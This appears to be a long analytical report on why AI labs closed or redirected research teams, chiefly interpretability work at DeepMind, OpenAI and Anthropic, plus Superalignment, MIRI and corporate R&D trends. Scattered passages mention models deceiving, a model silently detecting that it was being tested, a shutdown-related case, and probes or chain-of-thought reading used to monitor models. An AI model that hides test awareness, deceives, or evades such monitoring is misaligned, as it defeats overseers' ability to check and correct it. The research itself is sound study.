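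The team judged its year on SAEs harshly. In the first six months it learned little about whether SAEs could explain any activation in readable terms, because it measured reconstruction error without knowing how small the error had to be. It learned more from a few practical tasks. Nanda and colleagues also gave reasons to doubt that complete reverse engineering was within reach. Larger SAEs kept revealing concepts that smaller ones had left unexplained, with no sign of an end. When researchers disable part of a network, other parts often compensate, which obscures what the disabled part did. Models now also write long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, so there is far more behaviour to explain.

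The team also changed direction partly because it wanted its research to pay off within about ten years, and ideally within two to five, in case AGI arrived that soon. It raised the question of whether it had made the change to prove its worth to Google, and said it hadn't because it had a good deal of autonomy. Outsiders can't check that answer, but the team had published its scientific reasons nine months earlier, and people outside the AI companies had been recommending a similar course.

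### The defence of slow research

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher writing in a personal capacity, replied within days. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compared full understanding to a software debugger. A programmer without a debugger prints out a few values and pieces together a theory, which is often wrong. A debugger shows at once which assumptions were mistaken. Gao also argued that understanding should last longer than a trick that happens to work. Researchers who know why a safety method works have some chance of foreseeing when it will fail, which matters because AGI will probably look very different from current models.

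Gao rejected the idea that only practical tasks provide feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones that their explanation predicts, or disable everything outside the part they say is responsible, and see whether the model still performs as well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest such tests, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. Gao's own group had recently trained small models in which about half a dozen components explained a behaviour. In 2022, researchers explaining a similarly complex behaviour in an ordinary model had needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, for a total of over 1,500 channels. The comparison somewhat favours the new work because Gao's group built its models to be easy to explain.

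One reader replied that nobody could fully understand a large model, because it contains far more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. A person might look up the relevant details for each question, but would still have to rule out a hidden mechanism elsewhere in the model that changed the answer. If ambitious researchers settle for approximate answers, it is unclear how they differ from pragmatic ones. The reader still wanted most of the ambitious research to continue, because it was more likely to apply to very different future systems. The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about how many people should do each kind of work.

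Bau (2025) argued from a historical example in *In Defense of Curiosity*. Around 1600, Venetian craftsmen made lenses for spectacles, which were very useful. Galileo had no practical reason to point lenses at the sky, but he did and found moons orbiting Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had been trying to settle whether the Earth moved, and Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised example is closer to DeepMind's position because Galileo had a definite question and an observation that bore on it. But he could not have passed a test of usefulness, and neither could Darwin or Newton, as a critic of the DeepMind post pointed out.

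The schedule is the hardest part of the new approach to defend. The team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, and drops it if it shows no promise. Whether this rule does harm depends on how discoveries happen. Suppose every question has a 5% chance of producing a result in any two-week period, however long someone has already worked on it. A researcher then has a 74% chance of at least one success in a year, whether they stay with one question or change it every two weeks. But suppose a question produces nothing until someone has spent five months building tools and learning the subject. A researcher who always leaves after two weeks will never answer such a question. The second case seems closer to basic science.

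The DeepMind team accepted much of this. It said its members disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work to do, but that some of the field should do it, and that a researcher could check progress after two weeks and then decide to continue. It also described a project at Anthropic whose researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found something important, and who might have found nothing if they had begun with a proxy task. The team attributed their success to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack. Its main reply was that researchers enjoy following their curiosity, so the field probably does too much of it, and the next person to choose a project should favour less curiosity-driven work.

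That is reasonable advice for a whole field but a poor guide for a rich lab like DeepMind, which has the access and money to wait when others can't. It also fits poorly with James March's finding that organisations tend to neglect exploration because refining existing methods brings results sooner. The team may be right that interpretability researchers are an exception, but it admits it finds this hard to judge.

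A later critique, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that interpretability research faces a different bias, because it has to do the extra work of studying a model's insides and is then judged against methods that don't. The research that survives is whatever beat those methods, which may not be the research that produced understanding. Nanda and colleagues had partly anticipated this by allowing a proxy task to be a prediction. For example, researchers who claim to know why a model deceives can test their understanding by predicting which small change to the prompt will stop it. The criticism applies better to the March 2025 experiment, which only compared classifiers' scores.

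### Sparse autoencoders since 2025

DeepMind has kept supplying SAEs to others. In December 2025, three weeks after the pragmatic post, it announced Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. Outside researchers can therefore continue SAE research with better tools than before, much as biologists could build on AlphaFold's code and database. But the team itself has not returned to SAE research. Google DeepMind's *GDM Interp Progress Updates* lists five new posts from June 2026, and none of their titles mentions SAEs.

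SAEs remain common elsewhere, particularly in academic work. One group found them better than other methods at detecting personal information in text, though not when the text was all in English. They are also still good at finding things nobody was looking for. Researchers supervised by the DeepMind team used them to discover that models have an internal signal for whether they recognise a person or place. Strengthening or weakening this signal made a model invent facts or refuse easy questions.

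Newer methods compete for that exploratory role. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the list of features with ordinary sentences. One language model describes an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Kantamneni, who had led the critical study of SAEs the year before, did this work at Anthropic, where the method helped reveal that a model sometimes detected it was being tested without saying so. Like SAEs, the method has the problem that training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward a true explanation.

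A more serious challenge arrived in the autumn of 2026, when several researchers argued that networks may not need untangling. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata returned to the image model that had helped persuade the field of superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had made sense. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with its size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported that neurons in language models, too, are mostly quiet, easy to describe and predictable.

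In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron responded to two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it pushed the model towards the word "John". A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text, and the neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This supports the lesson of March 2025 that methods that learn from labels are hard to beat when good labels exist.

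These results are weeks old, and Cammarata presents the main claim as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, DeepMind was right to stop improving SAEs, perhaps for a deeper reason than it knew. But the team's doubts about complete reverse engineering would look weaker, because they drew heavily on the failures of SAEs and similar tools. A lab's good reasons for dropping a method therefore don't show that it is right about the goal the method served.

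### The team in 2026

Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, confirm that the interpretability researchers moved most of their effort to other subjects after the negative results. The linear probe had performed well, and the March post suggested using probes to monitor models for unsafe behaviour with little computation. The team has since helped build probes into Gemini's safeguards against misuse. It also investigates suspicious model behaviour, as in the shutdown case, and builds agents that report how changes in training alter a model.

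Some of this work is far from interpretability as the team once understood it. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the team took two Gemini models that had only been pretrained and gave them supervised fine-tuning on example answers. On a range of safety tests, the results closely matched those of the released versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The team concluded that changes to fine-tuning can do a lot for Gemini's safety, and it plans to try some. A reader offered a less flattering explanation, that Google's reinforcement learning for safety does very little. The experiment compares only the models' behavior, not their activations.

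The team had said that its new programme was broader than mechanistic interpretability and that it did not much care about the name. It now appears as the Language Model Interpretability team. It is still part of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, DeepMind's main group for technical work on existential risk. The leaders of that group write that they now concentrate more on getting safety methods into Google's products. Long-term work continues, partly to prepare for models that reason without writing their thoughts down, when reading the chain of thought will no longer be enough.

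The people and the organisation remained after DeepMind moved away from sparse autoencoders, but most of the staff working on the original question, how a network works in full, stopped pursuing it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic in December 2026, which leaves fewer large teams working on that question. Shah and Farquhar described the DeepMind team's place in the lab a few days before Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab in August 2026.

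## Interpretability at OpenAI after its first team left

Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's first interpretability team, left around the end of 2020 and helped found Anthropic. OpenAI did not announce a closure, and some of his colleagues stayed. The company continued interpretability research but did not publish its first major study of the neurons inside a language model until 2023. Google DeepMind also continued interpretability research, keeping its researchers but changing what they worked on.

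### The Clarity team and its circuits

Olah led interpretability research at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, after three years at Google Brain (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Who is Chris Olah?*, 2026). His team, Clarity, examined single neurons and weights (the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another) rather than trying to explain a network's behaviour as a whole.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, introduced the team's main project, Circuits. A circuit is a small group of features, often single neurons, together with the weights that connect them. Most of their examples came from InceptionV1, a widely studied image classifier, and one of its neurons detects cars. In simplified form, the neuron's activity is:

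car neuron = max(0, Σ weight × activity of earlier neuron + constant)

The sum covers many earlier neurons and many positions in an image patch, so an earlier neuron can have a different weight at each position. The car neuron has positive weights for a window detector at the top of the patch and for a wheel detector at the bottom. A patch with windows above wheels therefore activates it strongly, while the same parts upside down should activate it much less. Someone who knows what the earlier neurons detect can read this rule from the weights.

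One layer later, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. This was the team's clearest example of superposition, the mixing of concepts that researchers later tried to undo with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Olah and colleagues thought the mixing saved neurons and did little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appeared together. But mixing makes circuits much harder to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 relationships. The team suggested either "unfolding" a trained network into pure features or training networks that did not mix concepts. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic later tried both.

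The team's best evidence came from neurons that detect curves, which it tested in seven ways. In one test, the researchers set the weights by hand, following their own explanation of how the neurons worked. The handmade neurons behaved much like the originals, which would be unlikely if the explanation were badly wrong. But the team had spent thousands of hours on individual neurons, mostly in one model, and had only anecdotal evidence that other models contained the same circuits.

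Clarity also built OpenAI's *Microscope*, a public tool that showed pictures of what activated each neuron in at least eight image models. Producing these pictures for a whole network could take hundreds of hours of chip time, but Microscope let people look up a neuron in seconds. Each neuron had its own web address, so an outsider who read that a neuron detected cars could check the claim. Ludwig Schubert, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter did most of the work.

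### Who left, and why

On 29 December 2020 OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving to start a new project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". The announcement did not name Olah or Clarity. Amodei, who became Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that "Chris [Olah] and I left to start Anthropic".

The departing group told OpenAI that the group's project would probably focus more on research and less on products. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that Olah was one of seven employees who left over concerns about AI safety. The two reasons are compatible, since people worried about safety may well want to spend less time on products. But Quiroz-Gutierrez's profile was written more than five years later and does not quote Olah about why he left.

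OpenAI said in the same announcement that it would integrate research, product and safety more closely, and Sam Altman said its focus on research, especially safety research, had "never been stronger". The company made a similar case for integration when it merged its safety and research organisations in 2026.

A forum thread from the time, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, lists about a dozen people who left within a few months, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The list is second-hand, partly from Twitter and LinkedIn, and not everyone on it joined Anthropic. If it is roughly right, the interpretability researchers who stayed lost their leader and several senior colleagues who might have argued for their work.

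The team's existing projects continued for a few months. ML Anthology, an index of research papers, lists at least six articles by Olah and other Clarity researchers in the online journal Distill in 2021. One described neurons in CLIP, OpenAI's model for connecting images and text, that responded to a subject such as Spider-Man whether it appeared as a photograph, a drawing or written words. OpenAI added CLIP's neurons to Microscope when it published that study. The last article in the Circuits series, *Weight Banding* (2021), appeared on 8 April, just over three months after the announcement. Olah's former colleagues were probably finishing work they had started with him.

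### Language models at Anthropic

Anthropic made interpretability central to its research from the start and, in Amodei's account, "crucially, focused it on LLMs" (large language models). Its online series, the Transformer Circuits Thread, lists the Distill articles as its forerunner. The first paper in the series came out in December 2021, about a year after the departures. Olah had brought the research question to Anthropic, but much of the group's tooling had to be new. The group released a tool for making interactive diagrams and described a new system for running interpretability experiments on large models.

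The old methods worked only partly on transformers, the networks behind modern language models. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) explained how transformers differ from image models. Their layers all read from and add to a shared stream of numbers, so a neuron can affect another many layers away. They also have attention heads, which move information between words. One kind of head searches for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies whatever came next. Anthropic's group found heads like these early on, but it could understand only a minority of individual neurons, because transformers showed much more superposition than image models.

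The mixing of concepts inside models held up Anthropic's interpretability team until it and others found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could separate many of them. By 2024 the team had identified more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million would be at most 3% of them.

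*Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that Anthropic's interpretability group hired ten people in 2023 and had 17 members by April 2024. It estimates that the whole field had about 50 full-time jobs, so roughly a third of them were at Anthropic. The 17 included Shan Carter, who had helped build Microscope, and Tom Henighan, who was not an author of *Zoom In* but whom the forum thread lists among those who left OpenAI. Anthropic, founded partly by people who left OpenAI, had created more interpretability jobs than Clarity ever had, but a change of plan there would now affect a large share of the field.

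Once it could identify features, Anthropic returned to circuits. When researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they could trace how a feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which helped activate one for Austin. This explains a step of reasoning in the same way that earlier work explained the car detector. According to Amodei, the group had found only a small number of such circuits by hand and expected a model to contain millions. Anthropic's most recent major result is the natural language autoencoder of 2026, which describes a model's internal activity in ordinary sentences.

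Amodei set a goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems", but he expected a dependable "brain scan" for very advanced AI to take five to ten years. To meet the 2027 goal, Anthropic will have to show that its methods also catch problems its researchers did not plant or expect.

### OpenAI's later papers

OpenAI returned to interpretability with a method that used one model to explain another. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 read passages marked with how strongly a neuron in the older GPT-2 responded to each word, and wrote a short explanation of the neuron's behavior. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's responses to other passages from the explanation alone. The closer the predictions were to the real responses, the higher the explanation scored.

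OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, but only a little over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. A low score could mean that GPT-4 had missed the pattern or that the neuron had no single pattern to find. The method reduced the manual labour that Clarity's work had required, but it did less to solve superposition, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated features.

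William Saunders, one of the researchers, traced the method to an idea from Nick Cammarata, the second author of *Zoom In*. In *William S's Shortform*, Saunders described refining that idea at OpenAI and then managing a team of four that built a tool called Transformer Debugger. Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, another Clarity researcher, were among the 2023 paper's authors. So although OpenAI had to rebuild its interpretability research without Olah, it still had people who knew the earlier work.

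Saunders resigned in February 2024. That June, OpenAI published a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that split GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million features. Willison noted the same day that two of the paper's nine authors, Superalignment's leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left OpenAI within the past month.

Anthropic had announced its Claude 3 Sonnet features only a few weeks earlier. Researchers choose the size of an SAE before training it, so Anthropic's larger number of features does not mean that it understood its model better. OpenAI's test of its 16-million-feature SAE was more informative. When it replaced GPT-4's activity with the SAE's reconstruction, the model did only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the compute, so the SAE had missed a good deal of the information in that activity.

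In 2025 OpenAI tried the other remedy from *Zoom In*, which was to train a network that is less tangled from the start. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron had a few dozen connections instead of thousands, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*.

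Giving each neuron fewer inputs makes a result easier to trace. If every neuron has 1,000 inputs, there are up to 1,000 × 1,000, or a million, routes back through two layers. With 30 inputs each, there are at most 900.

In one test, a model had to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One early neuron detected quotation marks, and another distinguished single from double. A later attention head used the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copied the second's to the end of the text, where the model produced the matching mark. The model could still do the task when the researchers disabled everything outside this circuit, but not when they disabled the circuit itself. Across their tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar quality.

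In a companion post, also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao wrote that weight-sparse models were extremely expensive to train and run, and that labs would probably never use the method to pretrain frontier models directly. The paper includes early work on using sparse models to explain ordinary ones, which would matter more for safety. Anthropic had also set up a working group on more interpretable model designs in April 2024, after an earlier attempt that its researchers had come to consider the wrong approach.

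MIT Technology Review, quoted by the blogger mishka_discord (2025), identified Dan Mossing, the senior author of the sparse-model paper, as head of OpenAI's mechanistic interpretability team. So by late 2025 OpenAI again had a named team for this research. In 2026 it presented *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. This gave the 2025 result a wider audience but was not a new result. Other researchers extended the analysis to single weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, July 2026).

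### What the departures cost

Anthropic's first paper on language-model circuits came out about 17 months before OpenAI's study of GPT-2. Nobody can tell how much of that gap resulted from Olah's departure, because nobody can observe the research that his team, Clarity, would have done if he had stayed. The team might have begun work on GPT-3 in early 2021, with better access to large models than a new company could offer. It might also have kept studying image models, or struggled to get chips, as Superalignment later did. The gap partly reflects what OpenAI chose to work on after the departures, and it could have made the same choices with Olah there.

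The split also had benefits. Two groups applied SAEs to different commercial models within weeks of each other, and both found many interpretable features. This is stronger evidence for the basic finding than one company's result would have been. As with Superalignment's projects, neither company could end the research line alone. But these benefits depended on Anthropic's founders being willing to fund interpretability, and researchers who leave a lab cannot count on finding such an employer.

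A few people carried interpretability work from one project to the next within OpenAI. Cammarata and Goh had been on the Clarity team and wrote the 2023 paper with Gao, Mossing and others. Goh and Gao also worked on the 2024 SAE. Only Gao was an author of both the 2024 and 2025 papers, so if Gao had resigned, the sparse-model project could have had none of the people who trained the SAE on GPT-4. The papers would still have recorded the main ideas, as *Zoom In* did for both remedies, but not the failed runs and practical judgement that Gao could pass on in person.

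OpenAI's newer tools are somewhat less exposed to this risk. Microscope was a company website, and three people did most of the work on it. OpenAI has released its sparse models publicly, and outsiders can browse their circuits on Neuronpedia, an independent site (*Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*). If OpenAI's team broke up, researchers elsewhere could keep studying those models, but they would still need a lab's help to study the models people actually use.

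## How the closures compare

OpenAI continued its interpretability research after the person leading it left, but dissolved the Superalignment team within days of losing that team's two leaders. The table compares these cases with the others. The best-supported reason is the one that best fits the public record, which sometimes differs from the reason the lab gave. The table includes Foghorn, the seawater-fuel project at Alphabet's X laboratory, because it had a numerical target from the start.

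| Case | Stated reason | Best-supported reason | Who decided | Test fixed beforehand | How the public learned | Where staff went | Line continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foghorn, 2016 | Fuel too expensive | The same | The team | Yes, a production cost of $5 within five years | X's own account | Not stated | X published the research |
| OpenAI robotics, 2020 | Too little data; faster progress elsewhere | Better use of the people | Its leader, Wojciech Zaremba | None known | A podcast, nine months later | Other OpenAI projects | At OpenAI, from 2024 |
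| OpenAI's Clarity team, 2020–21 | No closure announced | Its leader left | Those who left | None known | OpenAI's notice of departures, which did not name the team | Anthropic and OpenAI | At both |
| Everyday Robots, 2023 | Cost | Cost, present and future | Alphabet's management | None known | Press, a month after mass layoffs | A few to Google's AI research; most did not go with them | At Google DeepMind |
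| Superalignment, 2024 | Integration with research | Lost sponsors and a losing contest for chips | OpenAI's management | A four-year goal with no agreed measure | Resignations, then press | OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere | In parts, at both labs |
| AGI Readiness, 2024 | None beyond its leader's departure | Too little evidence | Not stated | None known | Its leader's announcement | Other OpenAI teams | Some projects moved to Mission Alignment |
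| Sparse autoencoder research, 2025 | Poor results | The same | The researchers | A prediction, but no closing threshold | The researchers' own post | Same team, new topics | Elsewhere |
| Mission Alignment, 2026 | Routine reorganisation | Too little evidence | OpenAI's management | None known | Press, weeks later | Other OpenAI teams | Partly, until its former leader resigned |
| AlphaFold team, by 2026 | A changed strategy | Main goal met, and people wanted for Gemini | DeepMind's management | A blind test of success, but no closing rule | Press, long after many of the moves | Gemini, other science, Isomorphic Labs, rivals | At Isomorphic and in outside groups |
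| Preparedness, 2026 | OpenAI denies a closure | Too little evidence | OpenAI's management | None known | Press, about two weeks later | Existing safety staff, divided by risk | At OpenAI |
| OpenAI robotics, 2026 | General models can control robots | The same, perhaps with cost | OpenAI's management | None known | Press | Research and Applied organisations | At OpenAI |

The stated reason for a closure is easiest to believe when the researchers made the decision themselves. Foghorn's team and DeepMind's interpretability researchers ended their own work and published the numbers behind the decision. Zaremba also closed his own project, and admitted that he still believed in its approach. When management makes the decision, it tends to give reasons that would fit almost any closure, such as integration, a new strategy or routine reorganisation.

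Late disclosure makes the reasons for a closure harder to check, because outsiders often infer a motive from the timing. The Robot Report, a trade publication, dates OpenAI's first robotics closure to July 2021, when the news came out, although the company had made the decision in October 2020. A commercial motive would look obvious from the July date, because more than 300 applications used GPT-3 by then, but GPT-3 had only just gone on sale when OpenAI made the decision.

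### Five causes

Labs most often close a research line because they find a better use for the same people and chips. This fits both of OpenAI's robotics closures and the break-up of the AlphaFold team. In 2021 VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* gave protein-shape prediction as an example of the commercially useful work DeepMind was turning to as its costs rose. Five years later DeepMind had moved many of AlphaFold's authors to other work, including Gemini, which had become more urgent even though protein prediction was no less useful than before.

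From outside, closing a team to save money can look the same as closing it to free staff for more valuable work, but a lab that needs to save money usually dismisses people instead of reassigning them. Everyday Robots is the clear case of a closure to save money, because Alphabet closed it during mass layoffs and few of its staff moved with the robots to Google's AI research teams. OpenAI reassigned the remaining members of the teams it closed, so it saved little on salaries. Its second robotics team also had equipment and data collectors to pay for, so saving money may have been part of the reason for that closure, but the company has not said whether it is cutting any of that spending.

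Only the AlphaFold team met its main goal, and did so years before DeepMind broke it up. In a statement quoted in 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), DeepMind attributed the researchers' moves to its evolving scientific priorities. That explanation is closer to wanting to use resources better than to having finished the job.

Failed tests ended Foghorn and most of DeepMind's research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Both methods worked to some extent, but Foghorn could not match the price of petrol and SAEs did worse than a simple classifier. This is also a kind of opportunity cost, but the alternatives served the same purpose as the abandoned methods, so the teams could publish the comparisons without revealing their employers' other plans.

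The last cause is the loss of an internal sponsor, someone senior enough to secure a research line's share of the budget. Superalignment is the best example, although its shortage of chips may have begun while Ilya Sutskever was still there to argue for the team. Losing a leader is not enough by itself to end a team. Preparedness lost two heads within a year, and its work continued because a published policy gave it regular duties that someone had to carry out, whoever was in charge. Superalignment had a distant goal, and OpenAI's managers could put off giving it the computing power it had been promised.

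There is too little public evidence to say why three of OpenAI's teams closed. AGI Readiness may have closed because Miles Brundage left, or because OpenAI stopped wanting its advice. OpenAI has given no public explanation for the end of Mission Alignment beyond reorganisation. With Preparedness, even what happened is disputed. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) adds that Dylan Scandinaro, the team's former head, stayed at OpenAI to study the implications of AI that improves itself. It also reports that OpenAI slowed its next model in early August, after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached what the company called a critical threshold. Preparedness existed to make findings of that kind. Either the new arrangement worked on its first trial or the same people were still doing the same job, and OpenAI has not said who decided to slow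 the model.

### Research in other industries

Large companies were withdrawing from research long before any of these cases. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi studied 4,608 publicly traded American companies that spent money on R&D and held at least one patent. They found 452,297 scientific articles from 1980 to 2006 with an author at one of these companies. Over that period, the average number of articles per publishing company fell by about 60%, while the average number of patents roughly doubled.

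Part of the fall came from new companies that published little, so the economists also compared each company with its own past. Companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s cut their output by about 25% a decade, from roughly 19 articles a year to 14. The decline was steepest in the most influential journals and slight in the least influential. IBM's articles fell from 1,212 in 1992 to 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 853 to 3,626.

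Research might have become more expensive, or less valuable to the company paying for it. If it became more expensive, the research a company already has should gain value, much as old houses do when building costs rise. If it became less valuable to the company, existing research should lose value too. Arora and colleagues found that it lost value. At companies with established research, the stock-market value associated with one article fell from about $900,000 in the 1980s to $295,000 by the end of the 1990s.

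Greater secrecy is unlikely to be the main explanation, given the economists' data on 26,884 acquisitions. Even a buyer that plans to publish nothing should pay for a target's scientific ability. But in the later years, buyers no longer paid more for companies with more publications, though they still paid for patents. Companies gained less from doing science themselves, but they still used it. Their patents cited scientific articles at least as often as before, and the cited articles were no older.

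One reason companies abandon research is that competitors can use it too. In *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021) followed 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015 and the patents that cited them. They found that companies did more research when their own inventions drew on it and less when rivals' inventions did. In their 2020 draft, they also reported that citations from rivals' patents had grown faster than citations from the company's own. By 2018, only a fifth of the $337 billion that American businesses spent on R&D went to research, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research*.

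These figures count articles and money, so they are no basis for estimating the probability that a lab will close a particular team. They do show that companies that do not build AI have cut back on research for decades, so closing a long-term research line is weak evidence that a lab is hostile to the subject. But that decline was gradual, at 25% a decade or less than 3% a year, whereas OpenAI dissolved Superalignment ten months after announcing it.

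The 1920s and 1930s may be a better guide to AI labs. In *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues found that some companies began to pay for basic science in this period because inventions increasingly relied on science in fields where American universities were behind. Large companies in industries with few competitors were especially likely to invest, since they could keep more of the benefit. Today's largest AI labs are in a similar position, with few direct competitors and far more computing power than any university. This suggests that they will keep doing research that needs frontier models and be readier to drop anything that outsiders can supply.

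### Whether safety research is different

Safety research lines rarely have a test like CASP, the blind competition that AlphaFold won. Shah and Farquhar, who work on safety at Google DeepMind, write that a project to evaluate a model's alignment is usually "either important or tractable, but not both". Automated audits are easy to run, but nobody knows how much they matter for the worst risks. A test that a deceptive model could not fool would matter a great deal but seems out of reach.

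Having a test separates safety from other research less than it first appears. The researchers who worked on SAEs and weak supervision had numerical scores, at least for simplified versions of their problems. No closing test is known for either of OpenAI's robotics teams or for Everyday Robots. Passing a test doesn't protect a team either, as AlphaFold's researchers found. A test does change the argument afterwards. Biologists could say what AlphaFold had achieved and what remained to be done, but nobody can say how far Superalignment had got towards controlling systems smarter than people.

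The benefits of safety work also go largely to outsiders, though the economics of industrial research only partly applies here. A company loses sales when a rival uses its science to build a better product. It loses much less when a rival copies a way of preventing accidents, and it may even gain, because an accident at one lab could bring stricter rules for all. Shah and Farquhar count it as a success that their group's work helped lead to a tentative industry-wide agreement that it is important to keep models' written reasoning readable. So the main weakness of safety research is probably how little the lab earns from it, and leakage to competitors matters less.

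The record fits this fairly well. Superalignment's work on AI critics continued at OpenAI and led to a code reviewer the company could sell. DeepMind's interpretability researchers now help build Gemini's safeguards. AGI Readiness had nothing similar to offer a product team. OpenAI also gave up independent research groups outside safety. Quartz (2026) reported in April that the company was folding OpenAI for Science into the teams responsible for models, products and infrastructure. The argument was much the same as for absorbing safety teams. OpenAI seems to be absorbing any research that is separate from its main models, and safety research suffers more often because so much of it is separate.

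The cases give less support to the worry that no rival will fund an abandoned safety line. Anthropic took up Superalignment's problem and, before that, the Clarity team's. But Anthropic is one company, and labs can shift in the same direction. About a year apart, its interpretability team and DeepMind's moved away from trying to explain networks completely. A second funder protects a research line from one lab's decision, but offers much less protection when the same arguments persuade researchers at both labs.

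### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's change of course

If product pressure were the only threat to long-term safety research, that research should last longer at an organisation with nothing to sell. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, was working on alignment years before the large labs existed. In 2017 it began a programme to find new foundations for AI that people could understand and align. It aimed to avoid gradient descent, the gradual adjustment of a network's numbers used to train nearly all modern models.

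In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), executive director Nate Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. A year earlier they had still reported steady progress, though they were disappointed with the concrete results.

A lack of money did not force MIRI's decision to stop. Donors gave it about $6.4 million that year, and it spent slightly more than $7.4 million, but it felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. In its end-of-year update for 2024, MIRI wrote that it had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019. Its researchers were not being drawn away by a fashionable alternative either, since its leaders remained pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and had not yet found anything better to do when they stopped.

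MIRI's case shows that a research organisation can drop long-running safety work on scientific grounds, though the grounds were less clear than in DeepMind's case. Soares did not know whether the researchers had carried out the plan badly, the subject was too hard or the theory was wrong. Foghorn's engineers could name the price of hydrogen as their obstacle, but MIRI had no measurement that would separate its three explanations. It also kept most of the work private, so outsiders know its conclusion but cannot see most of the evidence. The conclusion is still fairly credible, because Soares and Yudkowsky were admitting that the research that had most excited them had not worked.

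Time pressure also contributed to the closure. Soares wrote that the field was "working under a deadline" and that the programme was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Although MIRI had no product to launch, it was reacting to the speed of the labs that did. The programme might have been worth another 20 years in a slower field, but it looked like a poor use of the time left.

MIRI dropped the line gradually. Some staff left, some explored other ideas, and some stayed to try to rescue the 2017 research. Parallel work also continued, including mathematical models of agents and of reasoners whose hypotheses may all be wrong. When OpenAI ended its robot hand work in 2020, it kept no smaller effort going.

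The larger change came in 2024, when MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority, while still supporting some technical research. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to halt frontier AI development for a long period. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee giving a personal view said the research push of 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing but was "absolutely the right bet". Its failure doesn't show that the push was a mistake, because a project with a small chance of a very large benefit may deserve funding even though it will usually fail.

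### The teams that nobody reports on

Journalists report closures more often than continued work, which distorts any count. Suppose a lab has ten safety teams and 30 others, and closes a fifth of each group over two years, which makes two safety closures and six others. If journalists report both safety closures but only two of the others, safety teams make up half of the reported closures but only a quarter of the real ones. The coverage of Mission Alignment suggests that a word in a team's name can be enough to attract this attention. Counts can also be too low, because they miss teams that keep their names while their members drift to product work.

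Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team is a safety team that lasted. It grew out of two earlier groups, Alignment and Scalable Alignment. Its members reported that it expanded by 39% in 2023 and another 37% in part of 2024, nearly doubling in size. Google DeepMind researchers put its size in 2024 at 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted. DeepMind's safety research had already continued after the departure of Jan Leike, who later joined OpenAI and resigned before its Superalignment team ended.

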